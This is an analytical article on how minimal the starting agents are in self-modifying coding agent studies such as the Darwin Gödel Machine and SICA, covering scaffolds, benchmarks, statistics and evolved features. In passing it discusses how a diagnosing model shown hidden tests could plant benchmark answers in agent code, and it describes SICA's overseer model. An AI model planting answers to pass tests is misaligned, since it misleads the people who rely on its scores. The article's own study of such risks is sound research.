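# Minimal starting agents in studies of self-modifying coding agents

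## What is a self-modifying coding agent, and what does it start from?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work, such as finding and fixing a bug. A self-modifying coding agent also edits its own source code to produce new versions of itself, and test results determine which versions are kept. Several research groups have built such agents since 2025 and reported large gains on standard programming benchmarks.

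Each run begins with a starting agent, which people wrote, and produces an evolved agent. Researchers report the gain as the difference between the two agents' scores. In most of these studies, the starting agent can do little more than run shell commands and edit files, so the size of the gain depends partly on how much the agent's designers left out.

### The model and its scaffold

An agent is built around a language model, a neural network that continues a given text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. In this kind of run, the weights stay fixed, so the evolved agent uses the same model as the starting agent.

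A model alone can only output text. It needs ordinary software, called the scaffold, to show it files, run the commands it outputs and return the results. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a general-purpose model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They sort self-improving systems by whether the model or the scaffold changes. Self-modifying coding agents change the scaffold.

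The prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives with each task. A tool is a function that the model can call by name, for instance one that runs a shell command. The control logic is usually a loop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, describes a plain version in its *SWE-bench Verified* documentation. The model takes one action, typically some reasoning and a tool call. The scaffold executes the call and adds the output to the conversation, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole conversation. The loop repeats until the model finishes or exhausts its budget. Each call includes the whole history, so the total text the model processes grows with the square of the number of calls. Small decisions in the scaffold therefore add up. For example, an editing tool that makes the model write out a whole file to change one line fills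 the history quickly.

Changing the scaffold can greatly change the same model's score, at least for older models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier edition of the benchmark explained below, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant files to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. In February 2026, Epoch AI re-ran key models after upgrading its scaffold together with its test environments and token limits, and their scores rose significantly.

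### How a self-modification run works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run that serves as the main example here. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses testing instead. It changes the code, runs a benchmark and checks the score.

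The run keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive at random, with weights that favour high scores and few offspring. For an agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). With no children, an agent at 50% gets a weight of 0.5 and an agent at 20% gets 0.047, so the better one is about ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children its weight has fallen to 0.05, level with the untried agent at 20%.
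2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's source code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted fix and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up in the form of a GitHub issue, the kind of bug report or feature request that programmers post on the code-hosting site GitHub.
3. **Let the parent edit its own code.** The parent gets this issue as a programming task like any other, except that the code to be changed is its own. The result is a child.
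4. **Test the child.** It first faces 10 benchmark tasks, which check that it can still edit code at all. A child that passes goes on to a larger set. On SWE-bench that means 60 tasks, and 200 if it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.
5. **Keep it or discard it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent. The ancestry of the final SWE-bench agent includes two such dips.

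Zhang and colleagues repeated this 80 times. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, leaving about 41 usable agents out of 80. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The modifier is the agent that edits the code, which here is the parent itself. This choice relies on Zhang and colleagues' explicit assumption that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks should also be better at improving itself, since changing an agent's code is a coding task. The agent cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and o1 does the diagnosing.

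Step 2 looks risky because o1 receives material that includes the benchmark's hidden tests, so its proposal could in principle put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues instruct o1 to propose improvements that are not specific to any repository. They also report that they inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, presents these results in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, as evidence that self-modifying agents could soon outperform hand-designed ones.

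Both rises are measured from an agent that Zhang and colleagues kept "intentionally lightweight", with a shell and an editor that could only overwrite entire files. People had already designed better scaffolds, and at least one hand-built agent running the same model had scored about as high on SWE-bench as the evolved agent did. If a run gives its agent a precise editing tool that other agents already had, the run has found a real improvement on its own, but the agent has only caught up with known practice. A 30-point gain could be mostly catching up or mostly new techniques, and the two headline numbers don't show which.

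### The two benchmarks

Each SWE-bench task is based on a resolved GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The edited code is then run against two sets of tests that the agent can't see. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to detect edits that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

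Many of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests required details that nobody could have guessed. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. It discarded 68.3% and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues used 200 tasks from this edition, taken from three of the 12 projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy). The first 60 came from Django and Sphinx alone.

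In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. An audit had found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. It had also found signs that all the frontier models examined had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

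Broken tests and memorized solutions hurt comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds, because a starting agent and an evolved agent that use the same model are scored on the same tests and have memorized the same solutions. A self-modification study holds the model fixed and varies the scaffold. The SWE-bench team also publishes a ranking that does the reverse, running every model in the same minimal scaffold with only a shell so that differences in score come from the models.

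Polyglot is a set of 225 programming exercises that Aider (2024), the project behind a popular hand-built coding agent, selected from the website Exercism. Aider tested seven language models on all 697 Exercism exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept those that no more than three models solved, including 66 that none solved. Most of these exercises require writing a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require changes to several files of a large existing project.

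Polyglot scores are reported in two ways. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model that fails an exercise sees the test errors and may try again. Pass@1 is the share of exercises solved at the first attempt, and pass@2 is the share solved after the second. On Aider's leaderboard, which ranks models by pass@2, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 52.0% on pass@1 and 88.0% on pass@2. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 because, they argue, programmers in practice have no hidden tests to consult. Their 30.7% is therefore not comparable with the leaderboard's pass@2 scores. They also used a cheaper model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to solve the Polyglot exercises, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the modifications. On SWE-bench, the same Claude model both solved the tasks and wrote the modifications.

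### How far to trust a score

A benchmark score is an estimate of an agent's true success rate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and a different selection of tasks would have given a different score. If the true success rate is p and the agent attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50% on 200 tasks that is √(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, and about 95% of repeated measurements would fall within 7 points of the true rate. On 60 tasks the standard error is 6.5 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula applies to independent random draws and 200 tasks from three projects are not independent random draws.

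A rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be due to chance alone. Even if the starting score came from only 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, a fifth of the 30-point rise. But chance could explain a difference of 2 or 3 points between two agents.

Selection creates a second problem. If 20 agents each have a true success rate of 45% and each is tested on 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 57% on average. An experimenter who reports that score will overstate the agent's true success rate by about 12 percentage points. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. A self-modification run generates candidates and picks the best, so its final score will tend to be too high unless somebody tests the winner again on fresh tasks.

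The staged testing on SWE-bench only partly reduces the effect of luck. A promising agent attempts 140 new tasks, but its final score also includes the 60 tasks used to select it. If luck raised its score on those 60 by 12 percentage points, its score over all 200 would still be nearly 4 points higher.

The Polyglot results come closer to a proper check for selection bias, because Zhang and colleagues chose their best agent on 50 tasks and then ran it on all 225. Its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent, which was not selected for its score, got 14.0% on the small set and 14.2% on the full one. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but a drop of 7 points is only about one standard error for a score on 50 tasks and could have other causes. Either way, the full-benchmark score is the one to use. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Polyglot run three times and got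 a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This suggests the method is consistent, but it is little evidence against selection bias, since each run presumably reports its own best agent on the same 50 tasks.

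## What exactly did the starting agents contain?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent gave its language model two tools, a short prompt and one attempt at each task. Zhang and colleagues print both tool definitions and the code changes that led to their best agents, which together show most of what the starting agent could do. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another self-modifying agent from 2025, began as a much larger program. Both agents started with weak editing tools that could change a file only by replacing its whole content.

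### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tools and prompt

Bash is a standard command shell on Linux. The agent's bash tool runs whatever command the model writes and returns the output. The shell keeps its state between calls, so the model can change directory or start a server in one call and continue from there in the next. The shell has no internet access, but the model can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror. Zhang and colleagues also ask the model, in the tool description it receives with the task, to avoid commands that print a lot of text.

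The editor has three commands. `view` shows a whole file with line numbers, or lists the contents of a directory two levels deep. `create` makes a new file and fails if the path already exists. `edit` replaces an existing file with text the model supplies. The description ends with "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported."

The prompt adds little to the task itself. It contains the location of the code, the text of the issue, a description of how to run the project's tests, an instruction to change the files to resolve the issue, and a note that the necessary packages are already installed. It gives no advice on method, such as reproducing the bug before fixing it or running the tests afterwards. The model could still do these things through bash.

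The model called tools until it stopped on its own, and the scaffold took the resulting edits as the answer, even if the model had changed nothing or had edited only test files. The scaffold had no way to shorten a long conversation. If the history exceeded the model's context limit, the call returned an error. The code had a branch for this error, but the branch did nothing, so the scaffold passed the error on like any other.

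### What whole-file overwriting costs

Suppose a bug fix requires changing one line of a 1,000-line file, and each line takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Viewing the file adds about 10,000 tokens to the conversation. To change the line with `edit`, the model then has to write out the whole file, which takes about another 10,000 tokens. With string replacement, it could quote a three-line passage and write a three-line substitute, which takes about 60 tokens.

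The 20,000 tokens from viewing and overwriting the file stay in the history after the edit. Over 20 more calls, the model processes 400,000 extra tokens as a result, although caching can make repeated text cheaper. If the fix fails its tests, the model writes out the whole file again to correct it.

Copying can also introduce mistakes. If we assume, for illustration, that the model gets one line in 10,000 wrong, the chance of at least one error among the 999 unchanged lines is 1 − 0.9999^999, or about 10%. A single copying error can fail a SWE-bench task even when the fix is right, because the hidden tests also check that the rest of the code still works.

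The problem is worse for very long files, because the editor cuts off long output and marks the cut, while `edit` still replaces the entire file. A model that saw only the first part of a file and wrote back what it saw would delete the rest.

The agent could get around all of this with Bash. The tool's description even includes the command `sed -n 10,25p` for viewing lines 10 to 25 of a file. Sed, a standard Linux text-processing program, can also edit files. For example, `sed -i '500s/old/new/' file.py` changes only line 500, replacing "old" with "new". A short Python script would also work. The description mentions neither way of editing, but a model trained on large amounts of code can be expected to know both.

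So the starting agent could make small edits, but it had no convenient and safe tool for them. Many characters that are common in code have a special meaning in sed's search patterns, and if a pattern matches nothing, sed leaves the file unchanged without reporting an error. A string-replacement tool takes the text literally and reports an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Adding one to this agent makes small edits easier and more reliable, which can raise the score a lot even though it doesn't let the agent do anything new.

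### Code that the starting agent did not use

People had written more of the starting agent than its two tools. Zhang and colleagues name `coding_agent.py` as the agent's main implementation in their repository's README. Their published changes to this file show that it already contained parts of a more elaborate agent.

Zhang and colleagues publish the changes as diffs, which list the lines an edit adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. In the first diff of the SWE-bench run, one of the unchanged lines imports a function called `score_tie_breaker`. A later diff uses this function to choose between several candidate patches (proposed sets of code edits). The function takes the problem statement, the patches and their test reports, and returns the number of the best patch. They say the evolved agent uses another model to pick the best solution, so the function presumably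 asks a language model to choose.

The same later diff calls two methods named `get_regression_tests` and `run_regression_tests`. Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. No diff defines either method, so either they were in the file from the start or an unpublished edit added them.

The diffs rule out an unpublished edit. Each one includes two short codes, which the version-control program Git computes from the file's content before and after the change. Three diffs modify `coding_agent.py`, and each later one begins with the code that ended the one before, so the file didn't change between them. The methods belong to a class that doesn't inherit from any other, so they can't have come from another file. The first diff also shows a line of an existing prompt instructing a model to run the regression tests. The methods were therefore almost certainly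 part of the starting agent's file.

People had already written functions for testing a patch, choosing between tied patches, resetting the project and applying a stored patch, but the starting agent did not use them when it worked on a task. Its function for handling a task only put together the prompt and started one conversation with the model. When the run later produced an agent that makes several attempts and keeps the best, that agent's new code was the loop around the attempts.

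The later change still had to connect these functions in a way that raised the score, but that is a smaller step than inventing the procedure from nothing. Because o1 received the agent's source code, it could see at least that the functions existed. Readers who take "two tools" as a complete description of the starting agent will somewhat overestimate what the run achieved.

The starting agent had few features, but its designers made new ones easy to add. Each tool is a file in a `tools` folder and contains one function that describes the tool and one that runs it. The scaffold loads all the tools at the start of a conversation, so adding a file to the folder is evidently enough to add a tool. Zhang and colleagues explain this layout in their instructions to o1 and give practical advice, such as avoiding endless loops.

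The Polyglot run started from a slightly different version of the file. This version contains a table of test commands and doesn't import `score_tie_breaker` where the SWE-bench version does. The evidence of unused functions for testing and choosing patches therefore applies to the SWE-bench run but may not apply to the Polyglot run.

### SICA: "minimal" and "sophisticated"

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe SICA's starting agent in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in a figure caption that it starts with "the minimal code required to support initial self-improvement", but in the main text they call it "a sophisticated coding agent, with a number of tools, sub-agents and oversight mechanisms".

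For work on files, the starting agent in Robeyns and colleagues' study was about as bare as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent. It could open, close and overwrite files and run shell commands. Opening a file placed its content in the text that the model sees, and closing the file removed it. Robeyns and colleagues confirm that the agent could at first edit files only by overwriting them, which they call slow and wasteful of tokens. After an edit, the scaffold added a list of the changed lines to the conversation and refreshed its view of the file only occasionally. This reduced how much the model had to read, but the model still had to write out the whole file.

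The starting agent also had a calculator, tools for submitting an answer, returning a result and exiting early, and a tool for analysing the benchmark results of earlier versions.

It also had sub-agents, agents that another agent calls as it would call a tool. The main agent received the problem but had no tools for substantive work. Its job was to divide the problem and delegate the parts to three sub-agents, one for writing code, one for solving problems and one for reasoning. The reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, while most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that the Darwin Gödel Machine used on SWE-bench.

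In one printed record of a maths problem, the main agent asked the reasoning sub-agent for a method and passed it to the problem solver, which produced an answer. The main agent then had the coding sub-agent write a script to check the answer numerically. When the script failed, the coding sub-agent called the reasoning sub-agent for help, and the corrected script gave a different answer. The main agent consulted the reasoning sub-agent once more and submitted the script's answer. The run used about 408,000 tokens and cost $0.71.

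The same record includes a call to a tool that starts a language server, a program that code editors use to find definitions and errors. Robeyns and colleagues do not list such a tool in their description of the starting agent. Either the list is incomplete or the record comes from a later version of the agent, so the starting agent may have had a tool for navigating code.

The prompts were also much more detailed than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The coding sub-agent received a six-stage procedure that included exploring the project, trying out designs on small examples, making the smallest effective edits, testing the result and cleaning up. It was also instructed not to write files from beginning to end in one go, probably to discourage rushing, but the editing tool required it to do exactly that.

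Finally, an overseer, which was another call to a language model, monitored the whole system. It ran alongside the agents, every 30 seconds by default and after important events. It received an outline of which agent had called which, along with their messages and tool calls, and judged whether they were making progress. If an agent was repeating itself or had strayed from its task, the overseer could send it a message. If that didn't help, the overseer could cancel the agent and inform the agent that had called it.

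The two descriptions can both be true because the caption refers to what self-improvement requires, and SICA's agent has to do more of that work itself. It has no separate model like o1 to diagnose problems, so it has to study its predecessors' results, decide what to change and make the change, which can take about an hour. A single conversation of that length would fill up with old material, so when a sub-agent finishes, the scaffold discards its conversation and keeps only the result. The overseer stops an unattended agent from repeating the same steps for the rest of the hour.

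Even so, "minimal" fits SICA's file-editing tools well but is hard to defend as a description of the whole program. An agent with a shell does not need a calculator, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent modified itself without sub-agents or an overseer.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

People may call a starting agent minimal because it has few tools, little code or a low score. These properties don't always go together, and a claim about one is weak evidence for the others.

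The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent had two tools, while SICA's had at least nine, only four of which were for working with files and the shell.

The amount of code is harder to compare because Robeyns and colleagues describe the parts of SICA's program but not its length. The line numbers in the diffs show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's `coding_agent.py` had 203 lines and its editor 155, while the file that handles the exchange with the model had at least 269. That program was small but not tiny, and part of it was unused. SICA's was presumably much larger, since it included several agents, the overseer and a web interface for following a run.

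The starting agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA scored about equally low on SWE-bench, at 20.0% and 17%, although on different selections of tasks. SICA's many extra components did not give it a high starting score, partly because each task had a five-minute limit. Anthropic's hand-built SWE-bench agent had only a shell and an editor, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but scored far higher with the same model. The quality of the tools and the conditions of the test evidently matter more than the number of tools.

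How low a starting agent scores also depends on the model and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested their Polyglot starting agent with three models. It solved 14.2% of the exercises with o3-mini, 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scaffold was equally bare in all three cases. The headline gain, from 14.2% to 30.7%, was achieved with o3-mini, and the starting agent already scored above 30.7% with both Claude models. Changing the model made less difference to the SWE-bench starting agent, which scored 23.0% with o3-mini and 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

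Knowing which features a starting agent lacked is more useful than knowing whether it counts as minimal when judging how much of a gain came from restoring known features. The table lists the missing features for the two SWE-bench starting agents. "None" means the agent had no dedicated feature, even if the model could have done the same thing through the shell.

| Feature | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA |
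|---|---|---|
| Shell | Yes | Yes |
| Editing tool | Whole-file overwriting only | Whole-file overwriting only |
| Viewing part of a file | None in the editor; the bash description suggests sed | None listed |
| Code search or navigation | None | None listed, but one undated record shows a language server |
| Advice on method in the prompt | None | A six-stage procedure for the coding sub-agent |
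| Running the project's tests | Through the shell, with a description in the prompt | Through the shell |
| Several attempts, with a choice of the best | None in use; functions for testing and choosing were present | None described |
| Handling of long conversations | None; an error ended the attempt | Sub-agents returned only their results; the agent could close files |
| Sub-agents | None | Three |
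| Supervision during a task | None | Overseer model, every 30 seconds by default |
| Analysis of earlier results | Outside the agent, by o1 | A tool of the agent itself |

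## Why do researchers start from so little?

Researchers explain this choice in a sentence or two, if at all. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent simple so that self-improvement "can be clearly demonstrated". Robeyns and colleagues say they started SICA with a sophisticated agent because they wanted "useful, practically relevant coding agents". They also call it "the natural approach" to begin with a basic coding agent and launch it in a self-improvement loop, but don't explain why its editor could only overwrite files.

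Jenny Zhang, the lead author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and her colleagues later extended the system to tasks other than coding. They kept the starting program simple to allow "a broad search space" (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). Two further reasons are plausible, although none of these researchers states them: a small program is easier for a model to change, and large gains take less testing to detect.

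### Credit for new features

"Clearly demonstrated" probably means, at least in part, that improvements can be credited to the run. If the starting agent has no string-replacement tool and one of its descendants does, the run must have produced the tool. If people had given the starting agent many good tools, it would be harder to separate their contribution from the run's.

But people can influence a run without writing the features themselves. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public logs of six Darwin Gödel Machine runs. On SWE-bench, an iteration could begin with one of three goals that the designers had written instead of a failed task: reduce empty patches, deal with the randomness of the model's answers, or handle conversations that exceed the context limit. The program considered the goals in that order and assigned each applicable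 one with probability 0.25, stopping once it had assigned one. The first goal applied only if at least 10% of the parent's attempts had produced an empty patch, and the third only if the parent had hit the context limit on a failed task. The second always applied, so every parent had at least a 25% chance of receiving a human-written goal. For a parent with both problems, the chance was 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

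The three goals match gaps in the starting agent, which accepted empty patches, made one attempt per task and couldn't shorten a long conversation. When a descendant has a feature that fills one of these gaps, the designers' goals may have led to it. The goals don't seem to have caused the rise in score, though. Across three SWE-bench runs, modifications with a human-written goal changed the score by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the others by 0.33.

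An obvious gap in the starting agent can also steer a run, even when no goal is written down. Early in the main SWE-bench run, o1 diagnosed three different failures, from two projects and two parent agents, and each time proposed letting the editor change a range of lines. The editor's description already listed "partial/line-range edits" as unsupported. By naming a feature they had left out, the designers made it an easy next step.

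Even when an improvement comes from the system, it's unclear which part of the system caused it. Rong He examined 145 modifications, each made in response to a particular failed task. The child agent solved that task 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the parent's other failed tasks, so there was no sign that the diagnosis helped with the failure that prompted it. The changes may still have been useful in general, since a better editor might help with every task equally.

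He also simulated runs in which modifications helped or harmed at random and had no effect on average. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the 50% reached in the real run. Testing and selection may therefore explain more of the gain than the agent's ability to improve itself, though the simulations don't prove that the real run worked that way.

### A small program is easier to change

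The Darwin Gödel Machine puts the agent's code into o1's prompt, which would be impractical if the code ran to 100,000 lines, but the agent's main file has 203. The starting agent also has to modify itself with an editor that overwrites whole files, which is easier when the files are short.

However, size is probably not the main obstacle. SICA's program was presumably much larger, and it still modified itself. SWE-bench tasks also require changes to projects far larger than either agent, such as Django, so an agent that couldn't navigate a medium-sized program would be unlikely to score well on the benchmark. A small program doesn't guarantee safe changes either, since nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code.

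### Leaving the design open

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define a hyperagent as a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the starting version, the task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. If the designers had instead built in a planner, several sub-agents and a testing stage, they would have decided in advance how to divide the work. Later modifications might then refine this division even if a completely different one would be better.

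In principle, a run can rewrite any Python program into any other, so no starting agent rules anything out. The starting agent only affects which programs a run is likely to reach in 80 or 100 iterations. A bare starting agent includes fewer of its designers' choices, but over such a short run, early modifications can constrain the search as much as the original design does. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's first ideas for features heavily influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. Poor early ideas, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to more poor ideas.

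Designers can also narrow the search through their instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt for o1 warns against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, on the grounds that the agent is good at choosing tools itself. This discourages, for example, a procedure that always runs a search tool before the editor. The warning applies however simple the starting agent is.

A bare agent may also have to spend part of the run learning things that its designers could easily have told it. One task in the *Hyperagents* study was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

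### Large gains are cheap to detect

Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, or about $5.83 a task, and say this is why they test most agents on only part of the benchmark. A weak starting agent leaves room for a large gain, which takes fewer tasks to detect than a small one, but they don't cite cost as a reason for starting with a weak agent.

Statisticians often plan a comparison with a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that if the two agents are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The second means that if the true difference is as large as expected, the test will detect it 80% of the time. If each agent attempts its own random selection of tasks, and p₁ and p₂ are their true success rates, the number of tasks needed per agent is approximately

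n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For 20% against 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.41/0.09, or about 36 tasks per agent. Testing both agents costs about $420.

Now suppose a run starts at 49%, roughly the level of good hand-built agents with the same model, and reaches 54%. The formula gives about 1,560 tasks per agent, more than three times the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At the same price per task, the comparison would cost about $18,200, not much less than the $22,000 Zhang and colleagues spent on their whole run. Most of the increase arises because the formula squares the gap, so a gap one-sixth as large needs 36 times as many tasks. These prices are approximate, partly because the better evolved agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

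Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison cheaper. Some tasks are easy for both agents and some are too hard for both, so only the tasks that exactly one agent solves help to tell them apart. If d is the share of such tasks and Δ is the difference between the success rates, the comparison needs about 7.84 × (d − Δ²)/Δ² tasks. Rong He reports that a typical modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, which makes d about 0.22. If the agents ran on two unrelated selections of tasks, the corresponding value would be about 0.50. At 0.22, detecting a rise from 49% to 54% takes about 700 tasks and costs about $8,200. This is less than half the original cost, but the benchmark has fewer than 700 tasks.

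Repeated runs also average out the model's randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks. One agent averaged 23.9%, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with no change to the setup. Results on individual tasks vary much more than total scores. According to *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a hand-built agent of that name, six runs on SWE-bench Lite averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, yet 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run.

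*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on the full benchmark takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. On that basis, two runs of each agent are enough to detect a 5-point gain and would cost about $11,700. One run of each would detect it only about two-thirds of the time. Repeated runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on new ones.

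A weak starting agent makes the overall gain easy to detect, but not the much smaller differences between the agents to be chosen from during the run. In the main SWE-bench run, modifications raised the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If d is again 0.22, a test on 60 shared tasks reliably detects only differences of about 16 points or more, so many of the choices between agents were based on weak evidence.

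A run could compare more candidates if testing each one took less compute. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model chooses between modifications, replacing some benchmark tests. In its strongest runs, the judge was a more capable model than the one that solved the tasks, so the gains didn't come only from an agent judging itself.

Cost can't explain every minimal start. Running 60 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini cost only about $5, yet Zhang and colleagues also started that run with a bare agent. The main limit there is that Polyglot has only 225 exercises.

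### How weak can a starting agent be?

In a self-improvement run, the starting agent has to produce the first working child, because the archive contains no other agent. If it can't edit its own code, the run produces no working children. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 80 attempts give it a 55% chance of producing at least one working child. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent succeeded far more often. In a control run where it made every modification, about a third of its attempts produced agents that could still edit code.

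Much of this ability comes from the language model. Robeyns and colleagues note that smaller, cheaper models can run SICA's starting agent and solve many of the benchmark tasks, but that modifying the agent itself requires a powerful model. Researchers can therefore leave out much of the scaffold only if the model is capable enough to work without it.

A starting agent must also be able to solve some of the benchmark's tasks, or to produce descendants that can. If every agent scores zero, the scores don't show which modifications help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had this problem when they used their starting program to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. It scored zero, again because of the answer format. They then ran 50 iterations in which the original meta agent made every modification, and repeated the experiment five times. The median score of the best resulting agents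 was still zero.

The same starting program also began at zero on predicting paper acceptance, but it reached a median of 71% when the run could modify the meta agent as well. The minimum competence a starting agent needs therefore depends on the task and on whether the meta agent can improve during the run.

Above this minimum, a weaker starting agent makes a gain easier to detect but harder to interpret, because more of the gain may come from adding features that hand-built agents already have. An agent that starts at 49% presumably has most of those features, so a rise to 54% is less likely to come from adding them. However, running each agent once on the whole benchmark would often fail to detect a rise that small.

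## Which features did the Darwin Gödel Machine add, and who already had them?

Six code changes turned the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench starting agent into its best evolved agent, and four did the same in the Polyglot run. Most of these changes added features that people had already built into other coding agents. The closest match is a two-tool agent that Anthropic built for the same language model and entered on the SWE-bench leaderboard in October 2024. The starting agent looks like a copy of that agent without its best editing commands.

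### The six changes on SWE-bench

The starting agent accepted empty patches. The first change adds a function that reads the names of the changed files from the patch and rejects the patch if it finds no files or only test files. After a rejection, the scaffold restores the original code, adds a warning to the prompt and starts a new conversation, with a limit of three attempts. The change matches one of the goals the designers wrote in advance, so it may have begun as a request from them.

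The function recognises a test file by its path, which must start with `tests/` or `test_` or end with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy keeps its tests further down, in paths such as `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py`, which match none of the patterns, so a patch that changed only Astropy's tests would pass the check. Astropy accounted for 22 of the 200 tasks but none of the first 60, so this flaw would have had little effect on the scores.

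The next change lets the editor show a range of lines instead of only the whole file. This keeps long files from filling the conversation and lets the model read past the point where the editor cuts off long output. The shell could already show a range of lines, so the change was mainly a convenience.

The next feature was string replacement, in which the model quotes the passage it wants to replace. If the passage is missing or occurs more than once, the editor returns an error, so the model can correct the passage or quote a longer one. Many later agents descended from the agent with this change, number 24 in the run. That agent also lost the old `edit` command, so the model had to make small edits or use the shell.

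Zhang and colleagues contrast agent 24 with agent 6, which tackles the same problem differently. Agent 6 keeps whole-file overwriting as the default and adds edits by line number and by token. Its token edits replace every occurrence of a piece of text without checking that it is unique. It also refuses line and token edits that change the first or last three lines of a file too much, a rule that would usually block ordinary edits such as adding a function at the end.

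Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, but the difference can't all be due to the design of the editing command. The version codes in the diffs show that agent 6 started from the original editor, while agent 24 started from one that could already display ranges of lines. The scores also seem to come from different test sets, since 23.3% matches 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% matches 81 of 200.

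The fourth change handles conversations that exceed the model's context limit, which used to end the attempt with an error. The scaffold now catches the error, prompts the model to summarise everything except the last two messages, and retries with the original instructions, the summary and those two messages.

This code may never have worked. It passes only text to the summariser, so it would drop the output of earlier commands, which Claude's message format stores in separate blocks. It also puts the original instructions in the message list under the role "system", which Claude's API did not accept there at the time. Unless other code converts that message, the second try would fail too. So a feature's presence in the winning lineage is weak evidence that it raised the score.

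With the fifth change, the agent makes three attempts at a patch, runs the project's regression tests on each valid one, and chooses the best using a tie-breaking function that the starting agent had but didn't use. One unlucky attempt no longer decides the outcome, but the agent always makes all three attempts, even if its first patch passes every test.

Regression tests show whether a patch breaks existing behaviour but not whether it fixes the issue, so candidates can easily tie. The tie-breaking function at first made every choice, even when a single patch had the highest test score. The sixth change corrects this, so the patch with the highest score wins and the function chooses only between patches that tie for it.

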